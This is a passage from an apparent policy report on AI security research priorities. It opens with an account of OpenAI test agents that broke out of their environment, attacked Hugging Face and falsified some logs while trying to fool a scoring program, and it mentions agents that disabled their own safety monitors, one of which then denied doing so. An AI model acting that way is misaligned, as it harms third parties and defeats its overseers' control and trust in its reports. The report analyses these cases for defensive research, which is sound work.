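| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The store crashes, and staff find that agents have gained administrator access |
| 7 July | Testing resumes after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
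| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to discover its role |

The agents got out through software flaws, but those flaws don't explain why testing resumed on 7 July with the wider problem unsolved. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. Its staff repaired the faults they found in the store, but the models still had the habits they picked up in training.

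OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

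The damage seems limited for an attack of this size. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said in its first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

### What remains disputed

OpenAI and the outside investigators give different reasons for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues say that within hours the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check their methods. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents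 could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

Both accounts have some support. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scoring program in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. Most agents had both motives, but the model judged the scoring program to be the main one about twice as often as the other. The team had no time to check these classifications carefully.

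The two reports also differ on concealment. OpenAI says none of the attempts to falsify records that it observed changed the final logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small tests. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, but if they refer to the same copy, one of them is wrong.

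OpenAI also argues that its ordinary safeguards would have made the attack much less likely. In an experiment after the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which makes the experiment harder to repeat. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' instructions clearly told them to use only the intended flaw.

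The investigators were not fully independent either. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public details from their report. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which were close to ones METR had already published and one of which OpenAI requested. The full extent of the agents' activity is also uncertain. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations by early October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

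### From outsider to insider

OpenAI's main warning about threat models is that criminals will soon send groups of agents like these against other organisations. Those attackers would still be outsiders, only faster and more persistent. For OpenAI, however, the agents in the July attack were insiders. They started inside the company's network with computers, credentials and assigned work, so at first most of what they did looked like their job.

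Cyber security researchers have long studied employees who steal or sabotage, and some of what they know also fits AI agents. In the 1950s the American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed embezzlers and concluded that they typically had a pressing problem, an opportunity and a way to excuse themselves. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks and a shared store they could abuse. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

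This suggests a remedy that a firewall engineer might not consider, which is to remove the pressure to complete impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 percent), yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Impossible sales targets can similarly lead employees to report false sales figures. Developers could remove broken tasks, or reward an agent for reporting that a task can't be done.

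Companies also give staff a confidential way to report wrongdoing. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but no agent did. Some of those agents saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would take little work to build, but agents would need training to use it, since others reasoned that reporting wasn't their task.

Decoys, limited permissions and monitoring for unusual behaviour carry over as well, and OpenAI is adding all of them. In one way, AI agents are easier to monitor than employees, because a company can read their written reasoning. The agents in July made little effort to hide their reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring of such reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but an alarm is easier to design for an attack that has already happened.

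An agent can also interfere with the monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October, both during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to avoid monitoring. Either way, security teams shouldn't give agents permission to change their own monitors.

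Some protections against disloyal employees work badly for AI agents. The threat of dismissal or prison probably means little to an agent that stops running when its task ends. Requiring two people to approve a risky action works because two employees seldom go wrong together. If each would wrongly approve a payment with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their decisions, the chance that both approve it is:

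*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1 percent and there is no correlation, both approve one bad payment in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, they approve about one in 200. Copies of the same model may well be more strongly correlated than that. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

The same difficulty affects anyone who uses AI to supervise AI. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. His colleagues on Wijk's team had to do the same. They had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. One of these agents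 described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The team found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

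## What do experts and reviews say AI security research should do first?

Experts who set priorities for AI security most often choose controlling what AI agents can do and protecting the computers that store and run AI models. They disagree about what should come first, in large part because their methods differ. Some groups scored how important each subject is, one asked how much progress a modest grant would buy, and others looked for subjects with few publications.

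### How 14 experts scored 68 projects

*AI Security Priorities*, which Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, ranks individual projects, whereas Buchanan's 2020 agenda divided the field into parts. Researchers from RAND and from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems, invited 30 senior experts to an interview and spoke to five. They used the interviews to list 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, which left 68. The participants scored the projects' importance from 1 to 5 and could skip any they didn't want to score.

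Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, including the difficulty of getting organisations to work together. The researchers also counted existing public efforts of a serious size, and combined the three figures:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term assumes that everyone working on a problem contributes equally. If nine teams are already working on it, the formula gives a tenth team only a tenth of the value.

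| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub for AI security guidance and tools |
| 2 | Sharing information on threats and incidents | Specifications for rigorous red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
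| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for AI that attacks its own host systems |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information on threats and incidents |
| 7 | Auditing protocols for AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-resistant hardware for model weights | Analysis of how AI capabilities could affect society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof that a system can't take certain actions | Standard terminology |
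| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

Many of these projects are not research in the usual sense. Gekker and colleagues class three of the ten most important projects, including the top two, and seven of the ten most cost-effective as policy or as coordination between government and companies. Auditing protocols and the risk framework for agents also consist mostly of rules and procedures, and counting them raises the totals to five and eight. A research council can't adopt a deterrence strategy, but it could pay for some of the groundwork. For example, the agenda suggests that scholars study which existing laws would let the United States respond to the theft of a model, and how rival states would probably react.

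The lists also use "AI security" more broadly than a funder might expect, to include work such as using AI to write safer code. This work improves ordinary software, so it is closer to AI for cyber security than to protecting AI systems.

Information sharing and the risk framework for agents are the two projects that appear on both printed lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness. In the underlying scores, however, only auditing protocols reached the top ten on both measures, ranking eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. The printed cost-effectiveness list leaves auditing out, which moves red-teaming specifications and incident response up to second and third. The risk framework ranked eleventh for importance and moved up to tenth when Gekker and colleagues merged two projects on information sharing.

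### Who would profit from the recommendations?

Auditing may be the best choice in the agenda for anyone who wants an important and fairly easy project. Irregular, the company where Gekker and two of his co-authors work, sells auditing. Those two co-authors also founded the company and own shares in it. Their disclosure statement lists four recommendations that could expand Irregular's market: auditing protocols, red-teaming specifications, security standards and public-private partnerships. Another author helped found Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could gain from three more recommendations. Seven of the agenda's 18 projects could therefore bring business to an author's company.

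RAND had people with no financial interest in the outcome review the paper. It gave them the full disclosure statement and asked whether anything in the interviews, workshop or scoring favoured the authors with a conflict of interest, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is more than most papers on AI security offer. The scores also came from the invited experts, and the projects at the top of both lists would bring Irregular little obvious business.

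But reviewers cannot check whether a workshop with different participants would have produced different results. Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop, and the organisers' first list of 60 projects probably supplied most of the 68 that the experts scored. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that Irregular was evaluating the AI agents in several of the 2026 incidents in which agents broke out of test environments. The company therefore has useful experience of what goes wrong in such tests, but it also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a more direct stake in testing standards than it may have expected.

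### What one expert's score can do

A bigger problem than the conflicts of interest is how few scores each ranking depends on. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the experts' scores to a scale meant to match the wording of the scoring guide:

| Expert's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a project's rank depends mostly on the share of experts who gave it a 5. Gekker and colleagues didn't publish individual scores, but for some projects only one set of scores fits the published averages and standard deviations.

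The nine experts who scored the deterrence strategy must have given it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. That is 422 points, or 46.9 per expert, the highest average of all. The eleven experts who scored confidential computing must have given it four 5s and seven 4s, which is 470 points, or 42.7 per expert. All eleven thought confidential computing important, while a third of those who scored the deterrence strategy gave it 3 or less. On a plain average of the original scores, confidential computing would come first with 4.36 out of 5, and the deterrence strategy would be joint seventh at best with 4.0.

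The converted scale is reasonable if the experts meant that a 5 was ten times as important as a 4. But even on that scale, one more rating could have changed the order. If a tenth expert had given the deterrence strategy a 3, its average would have fallen to 42.3, moving it from first place to fourth.

The case for the most cost-effective project, the resource hub, is even weaker. Twelve experts scored it, and their plain average was 2.75, below the middle of the scale. A single score of 5 accounted for 100 of its 105 points. If that expert had given a 4, the hub's cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have dropped from first place to outside the top ten.

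Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that one person's judgement can noticeably change a small group's results. They also call the agenda a first draft. The lists are more useful as a record of projects that informed people take seriously than as a ranking, since the difference between second and sixth place is probably meaningless.

### A survey about $10 million grants

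In *Expert Survey*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group a narrower question. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 (about one in ten) responded.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

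| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
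| Testing for cyber capabilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Most of these areas concern what a model could do, not how to protect it from attackers. Only agent oversight comes close to AI security in the narrow sense, and it is also the best supported result, with nine ratings on each question. The top area's perfect 5.00 comes from three people. If one of them had chosen 4, the area would have dropped to third.

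Multiplying the two averages favours areas that are reasonably good on both. An area that everyone considers vital but slow, with scores of 5 and 2, gets 10 points, while an area with 3.5 on each gets 12.25. This method suits a donor who has $10 million and wants results in two years, but it is of little use to a government with $200 million and ten years.

O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by listing separately eight areas that respondents rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million. Some concern a deeper understanding of how models work. The others are security engineering: access control, supply chain integrity, key management for model weights, and confidential computing. A small team can write a new test for a model in a few months, but to protect weights while a model is running, engineers have to work with chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers, and then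 show that the protection holds on thousands of chips. Ten million dollars is a realistic budget for a public project, close to what the British government first gave its Laboratory for AI Security Research, but it may not pay for work on this scale. O'Brien and colleagues recommend coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million and lasting two to five years.

O'Brien and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, and asked people to rate only areas they knew. This keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also means that many respondents were judging the value of their own work, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. They treat the finding as a strong signal for funders, which seems too generous.

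### What two literature reviews found missing

The British government asked two universities to look for gaps in published research. The first review, from Queen's University Belfast, was *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), by Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues. They searched for work published between 2013 and 2023, starting with about 18,000 publications and analysing 415. Of these, 323 were academic papers and the rest came from companies, standards bodies and governments. They included only work on deliberate attacks, which excluded AI safety and the use of AI for cyber defence.

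They concluded that academics mostly tested attacks and defences under unrealistic conditions. Of the papers on attacks, 60 percent assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the model, and 25 percent assumed that the attacker could easily interfere with its training. Most studied only image recognition. They found no evaluation of a defence in real use and no evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. They called for trials in working systems, or at least in industrial testbeds.

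The review also found that academics paid little attention to how people develop, deploy and monitor AI systems, compared with how they design them. This is partly because the team chose papers from the leading conferences and journals, which it says expect theory more than advice on deployment. The team acknowledges that this choice may have affected its conclusion. Its academic search terms included poisoning and membership inference but not prompt injection, so the review has little on language models that read emails from strangers.

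The second review, from 2026, covers peer-reviewed work since 2020. According to Lancaster University's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, the team used data-driven methods to identify more than 9,100 sources and found five gaps:

- ways to verify the integrity of the data that AI systems use
- the security of the infrastructure beneath generative and agentic AI
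- risks to and from end users, such as staff who rely on false or malicious answers
- the origins of data and of models supplied by other companies
- the safe disposal of AI systems at the end of their life

The team also described AI agents as an emerging threat with significant research gaps. Part of the third gap is a safety problem, because an employee can rely on a false answer even when there is no attacker.

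The reviews differ in size mainly because they counted different things. The Belfast team's 18,000 publications were unfiltered search results. Filtering usually removes most results, as it did in the University of Greenwich review by Vasudevan and colleagues. The totals don't show whether the field grew or shrank. The Lancaster and Belfast reviews agree that researchers study models more than the systems and procedures around them. Their agreement is useful confirmation, although both teams covered 2020 to 2023 and must have found many of the same papers.

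### An American agenda still in progress

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, are preparing an agenda of their own, funded by a $250,000 grant from the National Science Foundation (listed in NSF's *EAGER*). On 20 and 21 April 2026, researchers, companies and officials met in Washington to discuss what the project should cover. Ellen Zegura, who advises the foundation on AI, called the challenge of securing AI systems "incredibly urgent" (D'Amico, 2026, *Securing AI Systems*).

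The programme in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026) had sessions on threat models, adapting established security methods, AI agents and evaluation. The organisers allowed 100 minutes for defining AI security and 50 minutes for the final session on research priorities. That division seems sensible, because people in the field still disagree about what it includes.

The discussions will feed into an issue paper on research priorities and gaps. The National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* still described the paper as in progress on 20 August 2026. The paper is meant to focus on securing AI systems, not on the use of AI in cyber attack or defence, so it should be closer to AI security in the narrow sense than either expert ranking. In a separate project, the Academies published advice in June on raising the general level of cyber security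 to meet threats from AI (Galvin, 2026, *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*).

### Why the answers differ

| Source | Evidence | What it measured | Leading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekker and colleagues, first list | 14 workshop participants | Importance | Deterrence strategy, information sharing, permissions for agents |
| Gekker and colleagues, second list | The same scores, 7 experts on effort, a count of existing efforts | Importance, ease and neglect | Resource hub, red-teaming specifications, incident response |
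| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 experts, 105 areas | Importance and progress possible with $10 million | Predicting new abilities, tests for weapons risks and deception |
| Lancaster University | More than 9,100 sources since 2020 | Neglect | Data integrity, infrastructure, end users, origins of data and models, disposal |
| Martinez del Rincon and colleagues | 415 documents, 2013–2023 | What researchers cover and how they test it | Realistic trials, and work on development, deployment and monitoring |
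| National Academies | Two-day meeting | No ranking yet | Paper in progress in August 2026 |

A literature review can show that few people have studied a subject, but that alone doesn't show that it needs more research. There may be few papers because the problem is minor or new, or because companies work on it without publishing. Safe disposal of AI models could have seemed minor until July 2026, when OpenAI retired the model behind the Hugging Face attack and then found another version still running. Conversely, a search for gaps might pass over prompt injection because many researchers already study it, even though nobody has a complete fix.

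Expert panels can judge importance directly, but the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that government officials give a project 5 and everyone else gives it 3. On Gekker and colleagues' scale, a panel with 4 officials among its 14 members would produce an average of 29, and one with 8 officials would produce 58, even though each group's ratings were the same. The real panel had four people from government and seven from industry, and it ranked a national strategy and the sharing of government intelligence with AI companies highest. O'Brien and colleagues invited mostly people who had written technical papers and deliberately left policy out of the survey, so a deterrence strategy couldn't have ranked first.

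Priorities also go out of date. After the workshop, Gekker and colleagues interviewed more experts, wrote up 18 projects and went through peer review before publishing in July 2026. The workshop participants therefore almost certainly scored the projects before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The project on threat models for AI that attacks its own host systems was not among their ten most important, and the version they scored assumed that someone was directing the AI. They might well have scored it higher after the attack became public.

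Findings reached by more than one method deserve the most confidence. AI agents appear in both expert rankings, the Lancaster review and the National Academies' programme. The Belfast review doesn't mention them as a priority, but its search ended in 2023, before most of the research on agents was published.

The two panels agreed more specifically on confidential computing. O'Brien's respondents considered it highly important but beyond the reach of a $10 million grant. In the July 2026 agenda, it has the best simple average for importance but the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects with published scores. The panels reached the same conclusion despite defining cost differently, though the field is small and some people may have taken part in both.

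The UK government's call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure*, describes a joint research programme between its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. One difficulty it names is protecting model weights without making AI systems slower or less available. A company would have to solve this before using the protection in an ordinary product.

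## Should AI security be funded as cyber security, as AI research or as a field of its own?

AI security probably needs its own budget more than it needs to become its own field. Cyber security experts and AI researchers each know things the other group doesn't, and a funder can pay them to work together without creating a new field.

Suppose a scientist asks for a grant to train language models to ignore instructions hidden in documents. Cyber security experts would ask how the scientist plans to test the finished model by attacking it. AI experts would ask whether the training method is new and whether it damages the model's other abilities. The proposal needs good answers to all of these questions, but a panel from only one profession may not think to ask them all.

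### The case for treating it as cyber security

Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, argued in August 2023 that AI "is a type of software system" and needs the same protection as any other. They were writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Secure by design" means that a manufacturer treats its customers' security as a core business requirement from the first idea to the product's retirement, and that the product is secure without extra cost or complicated settings. Their argument has three steps:

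1. AI is software.
2. Established security practices work for software, so AI engineers should start with them and adapt them where necessary.
3. Flaws specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break in through ordinary software doesn't need to trick the model.

Other cyber security bodies agree about starting with established practices. In November 2023, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines on developing AI securely, which 23 cyber security organisations endorsed, according to CISA (2023). The experts at the 2022 workshop on AI vulnerabilities likewise saw no need for separate procedures. Musser and colleagues also recommend extending cyber security law to AI instead of regulating AI security separately. However, these sources overlap, because Spring helped organise the workshop and co-wrote its report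 before he co-wrote the CISA article.

None of these sources says that cyber security programmes should fund the research. Lai and Spring were telling companies how to build products, and much of their advice needs no research. For example, they want engineers to use existing programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

Lai and Spring also accept that some problems will remain after companies follow this advice. An altered image that makes a car misread the road is conceptually similar to other inputs that a program fails to check, but they call it "practically different". A research funder would mostly pay for work on these remaining problems, so the fact that AI is software does little to settle who should study them.

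### The case for treating it as AI research

Musser and colleagues also say that funders should view security as "a necessary component of basic AI research". They argue that developers make some of the decisions that leave a model vulnerable before or during training, such as how to protect the training data and which existing model to build on. A team that considers security only after training may be unable to remove the flaws. The people who design and train models therefore need to study security themselves.

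CISA accepted part of this argument too. It warned that machine learning code is particularly difficult and expensive to fix once in use, according to OODA Loop's *US CISA Urges Security by Design for AI* (2023).

The argument for funding AI security as AI research is strongest for flaws inside a model. If someone poisons the training data, a firewall can't remove what the model learned from it. The argument is weaker for the system around the model. CaMeL, for instance, protects an AI office assistant by limiting where information can flow, without retraining the language models inside it. How much of AI security belongs in AI research therefore depends partly on whether the best defences are inside models or around them, which nobody knows yet.

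The US government is trying this approach. SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security* describes a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation that covers resistance to deliberate attack, the interpretation of models and human control over them. The programme closely matches a recommendation in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The agencies were still collecting ideas from universities and companies in June 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the combination works. But it makes sense to bring these researchers together, because those who study how models work internally might discover why a model follows instructions in a stranger's email.

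Musser and colleagues can recommend both cyber security procedures and AI research funding without contradiction. A company could report a flaw in an AI model through the usual cyber security channels while an AI programme pays for research on preventing such flaws. Similarly, a car maker recalls cars with faulty brakes and cars with faulty batteries in the same way, but mechanical engineers study the brakes and chemists study the batteries. Musser and colleagues warn that individual authors don't necessarily endorse every recommendation in their report, so the two recommendations may have had different supporters.

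### The case for a separate field

The Computing Community Consortium, which helps American computing researchers agree on long-term goals, went further than the workshop. Mackoul, writing for the consortium, called securing AI agents in many ways "fundamentally different" from earlier cyber security. She lists questions that are hard to answer with current security models, such as how a person should delegate credentials to an agent and how to stop one compromised agent from corrupting other agents' decisions.

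The National Academies describe AI security as an "emerging discipline" in the instructions for a planned paper, which will cover where traditional cyber security models fall short. Because the description comes from the instructions, it shows what the organisers expected to find. The NSF grant that pays for the work uses the same phrase. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, from the AI testing company Irregular, also presents the company's research priorities as a "field-wide agenda", though Irregular sells AI security services and would naturally like the field to grow.

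A recent proof might seem to support funding AI security as a field of its own. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every malicious prompt, according to EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. His proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems about the limits of formal systems.

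But ordinary software has comparable limits. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs, and cyber security developed despite Turing's result. The remedy in the title of NIST's announcement is continuous monitoring and updating, which antivirus companies have done for decades. If Vassilev is right, funders shouldn't pay anyone to search for a perfect filter, but they don't need a new discipline to follow that advice.

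Supporters of a separate field would have to show that AI and cyber security experts can't handle these problems together. Neither organisation tries to, and both want more cooperation. The National Academies held their April 2026 meeting through a forum on cyber resilience, and one session was about adapting established principles to AI. Mackoul asks for stronger connections between computing researchers and cyber security practitioners.

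A better argument for a separate budget is that scientists who combine AI and cyber security may qualify for neither kind of grant, as the Paris Peace Forum found. Money reserved for their work would solve that problem. Canada's research council and its signals intelligence agency already fund such projects jointly, without declaring a new field.

### What would change for reviewers, students and victims?

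AI researchers have a poor record of reviewing defences on their own. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences from papers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted. They presented the results at another leading machine learning conference, so AI researchers also corrected the mistake. Still, a panel with a few cyber security experts might have asked for better tests at the start.

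Cyber security reviewers, by contrast, are used to attackers who adapt to defences, but Musser and colleagues point out that assessing AI flaws takes technical skills that cyber security practitioners don't usually have. Reviewers without those skills might approve a training method that makes a model useless for ordinary work.

Specialists in AI security would know both AI and cyber security, but there may not be enough of them to review proposals. Suppose a country has 60 such specialists, and 15 teams of three apply for funding. That leaves 15 specialists to review the proposals. If every proposal needs three reviews, each reviewer has to write three, and many of them will have worked with the applicants or compete with them. Foreign reviewers could help, except where the government considers the work too sensitive to show them.

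The quickest way to train more AI security specialists is probably to teach machine learning to people who already work in cyber security. Britain's cyber security industry is so large that even a small share of its staff would greatly outnumber the country's AI security specialists. But cyber security staff usually start work on a model after someone else has designed it. Musser and colleagues warn against "outsourcing" security to a separate team and want security experts involved at every stage of development. AI students therefore need some security training too, even if one course won't make them experts.

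The choice of funder has much less influence on who pays when something goes wrong. A court won't consider which research council funded a defence when it decides whether the developer or the customer is liable. Procedures and contracts matter more, and the evidence here mostly favours extending the ones cyber security already has.

In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, they found several gaps in the usual procedures. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use many other services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same model can respond differently each time. Participants also wanted contracts to define each supplier's duties in more detail, including who must report an incident.

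NIST is responding by updating its existing guide to computer security incidents and adding separate guidance for special cases, such as agents that exceed their assigned task during training or testing. Like CISA, it is starting with established practice and adapting it, although participants in its own workshop had said that the traditional approach might be incomplete.

### Is it AI safety or AI security?

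A funder also has to decide where AI security ends and AI safety begins. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), by Lin, Sun and Shroff, distinguishes the two by intention. On this view, safety researchers deal with unintended failures, and security researchers with people who deliberately attack or misuse a system. The paper criticizes researchers and policymakers for often using the two terms interchangeably.

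Misuse is the hardest case to classify, as the paper acknowledges. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safeguards, perhaps to obtain instructions for a weapon. A security researcher can say that the user deliberately defeated a control, and a safety researcher can say that the developer failed to train the chatbot to avoid harmful answers. Both are right, but the choice of category affects how research funding is counted. The *International AI Safety Report* includes malicious use under safety, while the British government gave misuse as a reason to put "security" in its institute's name. A government could raise security's share of its research funding by reclassifying misuse research as security, without funding any new projects.

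*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI safety and AI security have different aims and expertise, and that managing the risks of AI takes both. Safety often requires security. For instance, an intruder who can change a model's weights can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. But security doesn't guarantee safety, because a well-protected assistant can still send a contract to the wrong person.

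Intention is an even worse guide when an AI agent breaks the rules by itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like deliberate intruders to Hugging Face's staff, but nobody had told them to attack. Whether the agents "intended" the attack is partly a philosophical question, and a grant officer shouldn't have to answer it before funding research on preventing such attacks.

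Many institutions no longer separate the subjects. Guidance on AI agents from CISA and allied cyber security agencies lists "behavioral misalignment", a typical safety concern, alongside excessive permissions, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that the Alan Turing Institute names misalignment and loss of human control among its five priority threats, next to cyber attacks, and plans to study them in a large programme on "security risk".

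NIST may keep the distinction in its updated incident-response guide, which could have a Part A for cyber security incidents and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This would suit an investigator who already knows the cause, but the people who first respond to an incident often don't. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI had discovered its own role, so Hugging Face's staff would have started with Part A and learned days later that Part B also applied. The first steps should therefore be the same in both parts.

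Research programmes can similarly use one grant to fund a defence against both accidents and attacks, as long as the scientists test it separately for each.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

People who take attacks on AI seriously can still object to a larger budget for researching them. One reason is that ordinary software may be the bigger problem, as Lai and Spring's third step suggests. Someone who wants to hide from an AI security camera could design clothing that confuses the model, but it may be easier to break into the camera's server and delete the recording.

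Suppose an attacker has a 20 percent chance each year of succeeding through the ordinary software and a 5 percent chance of succeeding through the model. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works in a given year is 1 − (0.80 × 0.95), or 24 percent.

| Improvement | If the ordinary route starts at 20% | If the ordinary route starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 6.9% |
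| Remove every flaw in the model | 20% | 2% |
| Halve the risk from ordinary software | 14.5% | 6% |

Halving the ordinary risk helps much more than perfecting the model when ordinary security is poor, but perfecting the model helps more when ordinary security is good. Galvin reports the National Academies' advice that society must raise its general level of cyber security, which suggests that many organisations are closer to the first case. The attack on Hugging Face also depended on ordinary weaknesses.

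This argument applies better to a company's security budget than to research funding. A firm that hasn't installed last year's updates needs more staff time to install them, and a scientist who switches from studying AI models to studying databases won't provide it. Research also takes years, so funders have to consider which weaknesses will matter after companies fix the easy ones. Musser and colleagues say that the many flaws in ordinary software should not distract from dealing with AI flaws now.

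Another objection is that AI companies would pay for the research anyway. If a £10 million grant leads a company to cut its own research by £6 million, the grant adds only £4 million of research. Companies may spend too little because other people bear much of the loss from attacks, but they do fund some of this work. For example, Google DeepMind and its collaborators developed and published CaMeL.

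Musser and colleagues partly accept the objection. They advise governments to fund work that complements what industry already has reason to do, without duplicating or competing with it. By that standard, an independent test of a company's products is a stronger candidate for public money than a method for protecting its model weights. The company already has reason to protect the weights because they are valuable, but it may gain nothing by publishing a test that its product failed.

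Secrecy is a more serious worry for universities. The British AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research aims because the work is sensitive. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) promised to share the institute's research with allies, which is different from letting any scientist read and criticise it. Openness has been especially useful in this field. Athalye and colleagues could break seven published defences because they knew how the defences worked.

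Governments have restricted security research before. In the 1990s, American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program. Online shopping now relies on strong encryption.

Research funded for security can still be published. Canada's intelligence agency, for example, helps choose research projects whose scientists may publish their results. A funder can include the right to publish in the grant, with a short delay when a developer needs time to protect its users.

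### Did "security" push out work on bias?

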